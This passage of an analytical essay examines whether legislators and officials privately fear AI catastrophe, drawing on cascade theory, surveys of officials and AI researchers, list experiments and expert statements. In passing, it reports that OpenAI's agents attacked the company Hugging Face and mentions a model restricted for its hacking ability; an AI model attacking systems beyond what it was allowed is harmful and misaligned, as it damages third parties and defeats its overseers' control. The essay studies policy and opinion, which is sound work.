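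Lohmann solves a similar example with ten people, at least three of whom must join a revolt for it to succeed. Each knows his own cost of joining, which can range from zero to the full value of success, and each joins only if the chance that he will make the difference is worth that cost. There are three outcomes in which everyone's expectations about the others are correct. In one, nobody joins. In another, each person has a 3.6% chance of joining, and the revolt almost always fails. In the third, each has a 28% chance, and the revolt succeeds a little more than half the time. The group's wishes and costs are the same in all three, and only its expectations differ.

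The other two mechanisms are easy to imagine in a legislature. An industry might ignore one worried member but spend heavily against a bloc of thirty. A member who wants a reputation for foresight gets more credit for being among the first to warn about AI than for being the fortieth.

Which pattern applies probably depends on what an official fears and how many others have already spoken. If she mainly fears ridicule, the first colleagues to speak should help her a lot, because a group is harder to ridicule than one person. Once ridicule has faded, the main remaining deterrent is the time and political effort the issue takes, and she may be happy to leave that work to others. With dozens of members of Congress talking about AI catastrophe by late 2026, some of their worried colleagues may have reached this stage. They would be staying silent because others were already doing the work, and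 further evidence that many people shared their worry might make them more comfortable with that.

Cantoni and colleagues do not claim that their result holds everywhere. The July march was one event in a long campaign, under a government that still tolerated protest, so a student who stayed home could go the next year. They think people are more likely to follow one another when the outcome depends on a single confrontation. A vote on a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence might be such a confrontation, unlike a routine speech on the House floor.

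A related experiment shows that people can also keep acting without changing their beliefs. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020) used indirect incentives to get some Hong Kong students to attend a protest. A year later, these students were more likely to attend another, although their political beliefs and preferences had not changed. Similarly, a legislator whom a colleague talks into signing one letter about AI might go on to sign several more without becoming more worried.

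### Professing concern one does not have

A cascade can also lead people who aren't worried to say that they are. In the earlier invented example, a worried official gained 6 from being candid. An unworried official would lose 6 by pretending to be worried. Suppose that silence begins to look callous as more colleagues speak, so that she loses 8*s* by staying silent, where *s* is the share of her peers who have spoken. She will profess concern once 8*s* is at least 6, which happens when 75% of them have spoken. This increases the number of officials who appear worried and helps push the next unworried colleague over his own threshold.

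In Kuran's account of Iran, the Shah's supporters who went over to Khomeini had, like her, joined a side they did not privately favour. Such people need more pressure to join than secret sympathisers do, and those with the strongest views hold out longest. So the insincere members of a wave should mostly join late and come from those who never cared much either way.

In their article on availability cascades, Kuran and Sunstein explain how concern about a risk can grow in this way far beyond the evidence for it. People tend to think a danger is more likely when examples of it come easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Each news story or speech makes the danger easier to picture, so more people believe in it and talk about it, which leads to more stories and speeches. Others join in because they don't want to seem indifferent. Kuran and Sunstein argue, for example,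 that public fear at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls next to an old chemical dump, went beyond the evidence of harm to residents' health.

A viral warning from an AI researcher could start the same process. The warning could still be true, since people also spread true alarms by repeating one another. Even if every official who spoke up were sincere, they could all be mistaken about the danger.

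An official who zealously defends a position may not sincerely hold it. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy, 2009) reports two laboratory experiments, one involving a wine tasting and the other an academic text, in which participants gave in to group pressure and endorsed a judgement they did not privately hold. They then publicly criticised the lone dissenter. In a third study, observers took this kind of criticism as a sign that the critic was sincere. People who have conformed out of fear therefore have a reason to attack dissenters, since it makes their own conformity look genuine.

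An official who denounces colleagues for ignoring the risk of extinction may therefore be less worried than she sounds. Likewise, an official who mocks people for fearing AI might be doing so to hide some sympathy with them.

The most direct way to tell a false wave of concern from a true one would again be to compare officials' public and anonymous answers. If many officials were pretending to be concerned, fewer would express concern anonymously than in public, which is the opposite of the gap that hidden worry produces.

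Without such a survey, an observer could look at what officials do when they gain nothing by showing concern. A member who warned about AI catastrophe when her colleagues were still laughing about it was probably sincere. The same is probably true of one who spends staff time on the subject that no reporter will hear about, or supports a bill her donors oppose. The absence of such acts is weaker evidence of insincerity, since a worried member may think the bill is a bad one. An observer could also check whether a member says the same thing to chip manufacturers as to worried parents.

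Waiting to see whether officials' concern outlasts the news coverage is a poor test of sincerity on its own. Insincere concern would fade once silence stopped looking callous, but a single reassuring report could also end the sincere concern of officials who had based their beliefs on one another's.

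## Evidence on what officials privately believe

Comparing officials' public and anonymous answers would settle many of these questions, but no published study appears to have done this for AI catastrophe. Most of the evidence comes from people who meet officials and report what they heard. There are also a few anonymous remarks, some statements by former officials and one substantial survey.

### Praise for a book

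When Soares was seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, some members of Congress praised the book privately but would not praise it publicly. National security professionals were more forthcoming. Soares thinks he and Yudkowsky approached only seven. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time, which Soares suspects was a polite refusal.

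In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares explains how selective this evidence is. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Celebrities rarely replied to unsolicited emails. People responded much better when they had a slight personal connection, such as a friend who had grown up with an economist's son. Soares doesn't say how many members of Congress he asked or how many praised the book.

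Seven people are also too few to reveal much about a profession. Even if Soares had picked them at random, five favourable answers would be consistent with a true share between about 29% and 96%.

The security officials whose endorsements Yudkowsky and Soares published had left government, and their views of the book varied a good deal. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser on national security, called it a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly lead to "global human annihilation". Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, wrote that it raised "an incredibly serious issue", which does not imply that she accepted its conclusion. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote that he was sceptical that current AI development would lead to extinction, but he thought the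 book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

No sitting member of Congress is among the published endorsers, but at least one has since recommended the book. By early 2026 Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, had held it up at a congressional hearing and told those present to read it. He had already raised the subject publicly in a 2007 speech, saying that engineered intelligence might be a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons.

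### Meetings in Europe

The head of CeSIA, who has spent about two years meeting officials in European and international institutions, has formed a very different impression from Soares. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, written in mid-2026, most of these officials aren't worried at all, even privately.

The essay places policymakers on a four-level scale. At Level 0, they know that serious people think there is a big problem. At Level 1, they are convinced that AI poses an existential risk. At Level 2, they actively push for safety, and at Level 3, they do so even when it requires sacrifice or leaves them isolated. In the writer's median meeting with a senior policymaker, the policymaker starts below Level 0.

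The essay also counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and puts only about three members at Level 3. These figures can't reveal much about hidden worry, because a count of public statements leaves out any member who is convinced but silent.

The essay's first-hand evidence of people hiding their concern is about advocates, not officials. Civil society groups invited CeSIA to sign their joint submission, which named no specific risk. CeSIA spent two weeks deciding, pushed for the text to name the risks, and eventually sent its own submission that named them. The writer adds that, of the think tanks whose staff speak freely about existential risk in private, almost all obscure it in public. CeSIA itself once removed the page about risks from its website.

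The essay's other evidence on advocates comes from 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, a consultation on AI governance. A search found "cyber" in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Searching for exact words misses submissions that describe the same danger differently, and a later reading found that about 7% raised something like loss of control. Still, an official who read a random sample would have seen little sign that anyone feared extinction.

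The writer has a stake in this, because the essay argues that funders should support more meetings like CeSIA's relative to research. That argument is stronger if officials are ignorant, since a briefing can inform them but can do little for an official who is already convinced and afraid of her donors. Soares had the opposite interest, because he was urging advocates to be blunt, and that advice looks better if officials are already worried and waiting for someone to say so.

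### Why visitors may get the wrong impression

Soares and the head of CeSIA could both be right about the people they met, because neither met a representative group. In *Skepticism towards claims about the views of powerful institutions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tlevin (2025) imagines an advocate, Alice, who says a powerful institution agrees with her more than outsiders think. She may have inside information, but there are several reasons to discount her claim.

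Alice's contacts probably agree with her more than their colleagues do. They may have met her through a shared interest, or she may have persuaded them herself. A legislator who thinks AI catastrophe is nonsense is also unlikely to have dinner with people who campaign about it.

Her contacts also have reason to exaggerate their agreement, because she is more likely to help and less likely to obstruct them if she thinks they are on her side. Some are probably just being polite, like the congressional staffers who reportedly hear out inexperienced advocates and laugh about it later.

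Finally, Alice has something at stake, because it's easier to raise money and recruit staff for a campaign if people think the institution can be won over. If she has publicly predicted that it would change its position, she will want to be right and may notice mainly the evidence that suits her.

tlevin thinks people also have motives to claim that an institution disagrees with them, but that these are generally weaker, because there is less to gain from telling a powerful body that it is against you. By that reasoning, CeSIA's report of unworried officials deserves somewhat more trust than Soares's report of worried ones. The difference shouldn't be large, since CeSIA's work depends on there being officials to convince. tlevin would not dismiss either kind of claim entirely.

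Private praise is weaker evidence that an official is worried if unworried officials often give it too. Suppose 30% of legislators fear an AI catastrophe, and 90% of those would praise a book about it if the author asked them in private. If half of the unworried legislators would also praise it to be polite, then hearing praise from a legislator raises the chance that she is worried from 30% to only about 44%. If just 10% of the unworried legislators would praise it, the chance rises to about 79%.

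Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth for Congress. An official who raises a specific worry that a visitor has not mentioned is less likely to be merely polite than one who praises the visitor's book. The official at Soares's dinner raised such a worry, but knew what sort of people were at the table, so politeness may still have played a part.

Listeners can also disagree about what an official meant. After reading *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control, Vice President J.D. Vance was asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of hand. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends took this as a sign that Vance was set on racing, while Soares was encouraged that he was engaging with the real problem. They could all check Vance's exact words, which others can't do when an advocate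 summarises a private conversation.

### Quiet rooms and anonymous remarks

If members of Congress are hiding fears of AI catastrophe, more of them should voice those fears when fewer people are watching. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a low-key roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held with AI executives and academics on 16 April 2026. Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI was going to kill us.

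Members of both parties voiced worries that day, but mostly about dangers other than catastrophe. They mentioned federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, fake pornography, the use of AI in the war with Iran, and AI's demand for energy. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, feared that without safeguards the house would be "on fire" in ten years, though he didn't say that AI would kill everyone. The members seem more like a group with many different concerns than a group hiding a single big concern. But they were speaking on the record, so anyone afraid of ridicule still had reason to be careful.

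Rogue AI could also be mentioned in a more public setting. At a congressional hearing on 25 June 2025, the month in which Soares published his account, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* showing the last humans fighting an AI army that had escaped their control (U.S. Congress, 2025). He called it a nightmare scenario that should wake Congress up, but his main worry was that China would dominate AGI and use it for surveillance.

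*What Washington Says About AGI* found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members of Congress. If these members said little about any AI topic, their silence about extinction needs no special explanation.

An anonymous interview protects a member better than a roundtable does. In one of the few on record, a senior House Democrat told Solender in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher who had set off the alarm, was wrong. Dozens of other members were calling for urgent action at the time, so this lawmaker may have wanted anonymity because it was awkward to sound unconcerned. One remark can't establish how many colleagues felt the same, but it shows that officials aren't always more worried in private than the people around them are in public.

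### What officials say after leaving

Former officials no longer have to worry about voters or superiors, so their statements after leaving office might reveal views they hid before. But they may instead have changed their minds.

Wolfsthal worked on Barack Obama's National Security Council. In October 2016, Obama told *Wired* that he had instructed his national security team to worry less for now about machines taking over the world than about hostile people breaking into computer systems. Nine years later, Wolfsthal recommended a book about how superhuman AI would kill everyone, but he could easily have agreed with Obama in 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released.

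Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, is a better test because he spoke within weeks of leaving the White House. In March 2025, he told the podcast host Ezra Klein that he expected something close to AGI within a few years, quite likely during Trump's term. In office, he had mostly spoken about the administration's policies. He is unlikely to have formed this view in a few weeks, so he had probably held it while in government. But he could have expected AGI without fearing a catastrophe. Biden's 2023 executive order had also named AI models that evade human control among the dangers it was meant to address, so the administration had not kept the subject secret.

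Shanahan retired in 2020 and wrote his sceptical endorsement in 2025. In September 2026 he co-wrote the foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of security practitioners. The foreword describes the respondents' views on the risk of losing control of AI as "not comforting" and urges AI companies to take their uncertainty seriously. Shanahan sounds more worried in the foreword than he did a year earlier, although there he was reporting other people's estimates. If his view changed, leaving office can't have been the reason, since he had retired before writing either piece.

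Officials also change their minds while in office. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s, has said that he became much more worried about AI over five years. He was struck by an analogy with evolution, which has produced many organisms that survive by deception. If Foster had retired before saying this, people might have taken it as proof that he had hidden his fears while in office.

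Leaving office also brings new incentives. Rishi Sunak said in 2023, when he was British prime minister, that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most extreme cases, though he told people not to lose sleep over it. He has since taken advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic. Other former officials join think tanks or campaign groups, where a dramatic warning may help their careers.

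### Surveys

The largest body of private answers comes from the survey whose foreword Shanahan helped write. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran it with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that 111 people took part between 30 April and 15 July 2026, including retired generals, former under secretaries and people still serving in government. According to the think tank's page for *AI and the Future of National Security*, 47% of respondents have experience in the Defense Department and 17% in Congress, as members, staff or employees of a support agency.

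The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* has the main results on catastrophe. A third of respondents expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it, and 40% thought there was at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050.

Taken literally, the first result means a third of these practitioners expected an AI catastrophe within a decade. But if they meant humanity losing control of its future, it is surprising that 60% of the whole group put the chance of 10 million deaths below 5%. The two figures don't strictly conflict, since the third who expected loss of control could all be among the other 40%. Still, some respondents may have been imagining something milder, such as a rogue program that nobody can delete from the internet. The second question also covers disasters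 that don't involve loss of control, since an AI-designed virus could kill 10 million people, about 0.1% of the world's population, while humans remained firmly in charge.

The foreword emphasises a third result, that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they personally find acceptable. This is weak evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is. The majority would include someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 but would accept only one in 100,000, and someone who thinks the risk is 2% and finds exactly 2% acceptable.

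People involved in the survey have sometimes overstated its results. At the launch, one of the survey's authors said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, which is hard to reconcile with the survey's figure of 33%. The foreword says the sample size was meant to keep the group from being too biased in either direction, but a larger sample does not correct for bias in who agrees to answer 70 questions about AI.

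The survey's timing could also have affected the answers. It opened just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking ability led the company to restrict access, and closed just before news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Even with these problems, the survey is better evidence than any number of dinner conversations. It suggests that a substantial minority of people in American national security take loss of control seriously. But its headline results don't show whether respondents say the same things in public, or what they think their colleagues believe. In the foreword to Tkeshelashvili et al., Shanahan and his co-author offer a different explanation for the lack of action. They argue that practitioners have largely reached the right verdict but that their institutions have failed to act on it. An institution can fail in this way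 even if everyone in it says what they think.

Surveys of legislators and their staff have mostly asked about AI issues other than catastrophe. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reported that 44% of British MPs felt optimistic about AI and only 23% felt they understood its implications for society. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* describes a survey of more than 100 MPs in which 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. In the United States, the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reported that 57% of congressional aides wanted a combination of federal and state AI rules. An MP terrified of superintelligence could have given the same answers to the British questions as one who had never heard of it.

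### The list experiment

Nervous officials may not believe a researcher's promise of confidentiality. In a list experiment, they never have to give the sensitive answer directly.

The researchers randomly divide officials into two groups. One group sees four ordinary statements about AI, for example that government agencies are adopting it too slowly or that limits on chip exports should be tighter. The other group sees the same four and a fifth, that AI could cause human extinction this century. Officials report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. Since the groups should otherwise be alike, the researchers can estimate the share of officials who agree with the fifth statement from the difference between the groups' average answers.

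Suppose the average is 1.9 for the short list and 2.3 for the long one. The difference of 0.4 implies that 40% of officials think AI could cause extinction. If an official answers "two", nobody can tell whether extinction was one of the two. But she loses this protection if she agrees with everything on the long list, so researchers try to choose statements so that few people will agree with all of them.

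The political scientists Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter used this method in 2015 to test whether Russians who told pollsters they supported Vladimir Putin really did. Some people saw a list of three politicians, and others saw the same list with Putin added. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), they estimated his support at about 80%, within ten percentage points of what people said when asked directly, and concluded that most of it was genuine.

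When they repeated the list experiment in 2020 and 2021, the lists implied considerably less support than the direct questions did. More Russians might have been hiding their opposition by then. But in a 2023 note, the researchers warned that people may count fewer items when a list is longer, even if the extra item is harmless. They could not be sure how much of the gap came from fear and how much from undercounting.

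Undercounting makes the extra item on the long list look less popular than it is. This exaggerates hidden opposition to Putin, but in a study of AI it would understate officials' hidden worry about extinction. If undercounting lowered the long list's average by 0.1, the experiment would show that 40% of officials were worried when the true share was 50%.

List experiments also need large samples. Suppose 200 officials see each list, and the standard deviation of the answers in each group is 1. The standard error of the difference is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1, so the 95% interval extends about 0.2 on either side of the estimate. If the estimated share of worried officials is 40%, the interval runs from about 20% to 60%. If the same 400 officials had honestly answered a direct question, it would have run from about 35% to 45%.

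With the same standard deviation and the same estimate of 40%, groups of other sizes would give these results:

| Who takes part | People per list | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A committee of 20 | 10 | Every possible share |
| All 100 senators | 50 | 1% to 79% |
| 400 officials | 200 | 20% to 60% |
| All 535 members of Congress | 267 or 268 | 23% to 57% |
| 2,060 policymakers and staff | 1,030 | 31% to 49% |

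Even if all 100 senators took part, the experiment could barely distinguish a Senate with one worried member from a Senate with 79, because the result depends on which senators happen to see which list. A direct question would give an exact result if all 100 answered it honestly.

Preference falsification is harder still to detect, because researchers need to find a gap between the share of officials who admit to a belief and the share who hold it. Suppose 25% of officials admit to fearing extinction when asked directly, but 40% actually fear it. An experiment on 400 officials could easily miss this gap, because the uncertainty around its 40% estimate would run from 20% to 60%, which includes 25%. With 2,060 people, the range would be narrow enough to exclude 25%.

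A sample that large is possible. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that the consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff about their use of AI, though Penta got this many by combining Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Congress has about 12,000 aides, according to the Institute for Family Studies, so researchers could run a large experiment on aides alone. But their average age is 27, and they may see AI quite differently from the members they work for.

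Researchers can get a more precise estimate from a small group by choosing ordinary statements so that most people who agree with one disagree with another, which makes the counts vary less. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the range for the Senate would narrow to between 20% and 60%. That is still too wide to tell a worried majority from a small minority.

For a committee of 20, a secret ballot would work better. Each member could mark yes or no on an identical slip and put it in a box, and the count would be exact if they all answered honestly. They would still have to trust that nobody would recognise their slip, and a unanimous result would reveal how everyone had voted. Breaking the result down by party could also expose individuals, since there might be only one or two worried Republicans, and their colleagues would probably try to guess who they were.

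## How expert statements might change official speech, and how to tell

Suppose a careful survey found that many officials privately fear an AI catastrophe. It would still not be obvious why a statement signed by scientists should get them to say so in public. People who expect this seem to rely on an argument like the following:

1. AI experts widely share the concern.
2. A public statement makes this common knowledge among officials.
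3. Officials infer that their colleagues share the concern too, or will at least respect it.
4. Speaking about it therefore costs them less.
5. Officials who were already worried speak.

### Do AI experts share the concern?

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest survey, in December 2024, it wrote to nearly 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the results, which came out in September 2026. Researchers gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

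*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a year earlier the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The question covers nearly the same outcomes as "AI catastrophe" here, but people who quote the result often leave out half of the question. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Some respondents may instead have been thinking of a future in which humans survive without power.

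A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. The commentator Richard Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that 2% and 17% chances of extinction call for much the same policy. The reader has a point, but an official would still have trouble summarizing for her colleagues what "the experts" think.

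AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method, mostly using the 2023 round. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. People who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. So worried researchers probably didn't produce the result by replying more often. But this defence makes the figure less impressive as expert judgement, because researchers who have thought little about the impact of such machines don't have much expertise in it. AI Impacts itself says people should treat the numbers as rough estimates.

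Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that the survey's framing inflates the danger. Framing does affect other answers. In the 2024 round, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but did not expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098. Selection could bias the results the other way, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field.

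### The 3% figure

People who think the fear of extinction is confined to a fringe often cite the University College London survey mentioned earlier. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in the summer of 2024. Only about 3% of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%).

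This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, because AI Impacts asked how likely an outcome was, while the other survey asked people to choose their greatest worry. A researcher might give extinction a 10% chance, think it is decades away, and worry more about the fake videos people are already watching.

The same people can give both kinds of answer. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes a small October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers that showed a similar pattern. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or higher, but they most often chose malicious use as the main danger for the next ten years.

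The 3% figure also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%) and "disempowerment" (1%). An answer could belong to up to three categories, so adding the percentages could count some answers more than once. Even with no overlap, these three categories together with the original 3% would total only about 10%.

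Karanam's conclusion that researchers are generally unconcerned about an existential threat doesn't follow from what they named as their greatest worry. Better evidence is that 87% in the same survey thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. It's hard to see how someone who took a 10% chance of extinction literally could agree, although that figure comes from another survey with a different sample.

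The surveys' critics also disagree about response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6% for their own survey, while AI Impacts says it was 4%. Both figures seem to be right. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, and they analysed the answers of 4,260 (about 4%).

So the first step of the argument holds in a modest form. Many AI researchers think the danger is far from negligible, but few say it is what worries them most. They also disagree about what to do. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% preferred faster progress over the next five years, 34% slower, and 29% the current pace.

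Expert surveys that use the word "catastrophic" more loosely could easily mislead officials. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. But the examples of such outcomes include financial losses of more than $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause.

### What a list of signatories shows

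Even a statement that everyone has read makes only certain facts common knowledge. Readers learn who signed, but not how many people declined to sign or were never asked. In 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, warned people who had campaigned about extinction risk not to conclude that everyone now agreed with them. He thought the growing number of senior signatories was making it easier for worried researchers to speak up, but guessed that most AI researchers still did not see the danger as serious and imminent.

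The later surveys don't prove him wrong, because a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance, with no date attached, may not think it is imminent. Collections of expert warnings also select for people who want to warn. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, several of whom spoke openly about extinction. The organisers found them through personal contacts and acknowledge that people from safety teams are overrepresented.

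Ó hÉigeartaigh also worried about the politicians who were staking their reputations on the issue. He thought AI that could cause extinction was probably more than ten years away. If nothing terrible had happened by 2028, the politicians might look silly, and it would be harder to persuade anyone the next time. Some readers replied that AI would keep doing impressive and alarming things, so few people would think the warnings had been foolish. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, a statement could make it easier for politicians to speak this year but harder later.

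Other critics question the signatories' motives. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives talk about extinction to distract from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the 2023 statement that September and seconds later praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed.

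One reply is that many of the best-known signatories, including Bengio, were academics with no AI company to promote. Another is that the heads of the biggest technology companies mostly dismissed the danger, though they would have had reason to warn of it too if talk of extinction were good for business. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because a company that sells chips and a company that wants to be trusted with superintelligence have different interests.

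The claim about distraction is easier to test. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe. These readers became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Politicians could still have more limited attention than people answering a survey.

An official deciding whether to cite a statement has to consider how her colleagues will see the signatories, whatever the signatories' real motives. A colleague can say she has fallen for industry marketing if she cites the heads of AI companies, or that she is repeating activists if she cites a researcher who resigned in protest. Citing academics with no stake in the industry or in activism would protect her better.

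### From scientists to colleagues

The argument's weakest step is the inference from what scientists think to what officials think. The argument works better for AI researchers, who could see senior members of their own field among the 2023 statement's signatories, than for legislators, who could see almost none of their colleagues there.

David, from the invented committee described earlier, fears an AI catastrophe and thinks only two of his 19 colleagues agree, although 11 do. One morning a statement by hundreds of scientists is on every front page. He learns a lot about the scientists' views, but he has seen no vote, speech or show of hands by the other members.

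He might expect the statement to persuade some of his colleagues. If he thinks 17 are unconvinced and gives each a 10% chance of being persuaded, his estimate of how many are convinced rises from 2 to 3.7. An anonymous poll of the committee would have raised it to 11.

He could also revise his view of his colleagues indirectly. Perhaps he thought they were unconcerned because he thought all sensible people were. Now that he knows some eminent scientists are worried, he may wonder whether his colleagues are too. How much he should revise his view depends on how closely he thinks politicians follow scientists on this subject. The anonymous House Democrat quoted earlier did not think they follow them closely.

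The argument is stronger if David needs only his colleagues' respect. Even if they all think Hinton is mistaken, they can find it hard to laugh at someone for agreeing with a Turing Award winner. But then David is relying on the scientists' reputations and hasn't learned that his colleagues are worried. He also doesn't need the statement to be common knowledge beforehand, since he can bring a copy to the meeting and read out the names.

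Neither version helps Carla, who is afraid of her biggest donor, unless the donor finds the statement impressive. And if few officials are worried, few will speak up when it becomes safer to do so.

### Five ways a statement might work

Officials might start talking about AI catastrophe after an expert statement for at least five reasons that don't depend on this argument being correct.

Expert statements might change official speech through authority, meaning that officials learn from the experts. For example, an official who had never thought about AI catastrophe might read that Hinton and Bengio take it seriously and begin to worry.

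Corrected perception of colleagues means a worried official learns that more of her colleagues share her worry than she had thought. She can learn this privately.

Common knowledge requires more, because worried officials must also be confident that the others know. They can then expect one another to speak.

Cover is the protection from blame that an official gains by attributing a claim to recognised experts. An official who would not dare to say "I am worried" can say "the leading scientists in the field are warning us". If people later mock the claim, she can reply that she was repeating the best advice available.

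Attention means that the statement puts the subject in the news. Reporters ask officials about it, and the officials have to say something.

| Mechanism | Officials' own beliefs | Beliefs about colleagues | Speech | Who speaks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | More officials worry | They may expect colleagues to be persuaded too | More expressions of worry, in private as well as in public | Officials who knew little about the danger and trust scientists |
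| Corrected perception | Unchanged | Estimates of how many colleagues worry become more accurate | More public warnings, even if each official learned the facts privately | Worried officials who had underestimated their colleagues most |
| Common knowledge | Unchanged | More confidence that colleagues know the worry is shared | More public warnings after a public event, but not after private messages | Worried officials who witnessed the event together, speaking at about the same time |
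| Cover | Unchanged | Little change | More public warnings, with frequent mention of the experts | Worried officials with no technical standing of their own |
| Attention | Little change | Little change | More comments of every kind, including dismissals, until the news moves on | Officials whom reporters call, such as committee chairs |

All five explanations predict that officials will talk more about AI catastrophe after a statement, so counting their speeches will not distinguish between them. The other columns are more useful for that. For example, if the first member of Congress to speak after a statement were Bill Foster, a physicist, cover would be a poor explanation, because he hardly needs to borrow a scientist's credibility.

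Unlike the other mechanisms, authority can work even if officials have no hidden worry. If the head of CeSIA is right that most senior policymakers don't know that serious people see a problem, a statement could do a great deal by telling them. In that case, campaigners who thought they were ending officials' silence about existing worries would actually be informing them of the experts' concern.

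The mechanisms can also follow one another. A statement by scientists might give a few officials cover to speak, and their speeches might then reveal to colleagues that these officials were worried. The speeches would then have corrected the misperception, and the scientists' statement would have contributed only indirectly.

### Experiments on expert consensus

Psychologists have often tested how expert authority affects opinion, mostly with messages about climate change. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed that a person's estimate of scientific agreement is a "gateway belief", meaning that people who learn that most scientists agree become more convinced and more worried themselves, and then more willing to support action. In their experiment with 1,104 Americans, people who read that 97% of climate scientists thought humans were causing climate change raised their estimates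 of that agreement by about 13 percentage points.

Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, reanalysed the data and argued that the message had made hardly any difference to people's own beliefs or their support for action. Van der Linden and colleagues had inferred those effects from two findings, that the message raised estimates of agreement and that people with higher estimates were more worried. The second finding is only a correlation, and people who are already worried about the climate may be more inclined to believe that scientists agree with them.

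In 2019 van der Linden and colleagues published a replication with more than 6,000 people. Participants' estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 16 points, but their own beliefs and worry again changed much less.

Later studies suggest that telling people about a scientific consensus changes their own views, but only a little. A 2022 meta-analysis by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues covered 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. Hearing about the consensus raised people's estimates of agreement among scientists by 0.55 standard deviations and their belief in the facts by 0.12.

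In 2024 Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues reported how 10,527 people in 27 countries responded to a message about the scientific consensus on climate change. The message raised people's estimates of agreement among scientists by 0.47 standard deviations and their worry by 0.05, but had no direct effect on their support for public action. If worry follows a bell curve, an increase of 0.05 moves the median person from the 50th to the 52nd percentile.

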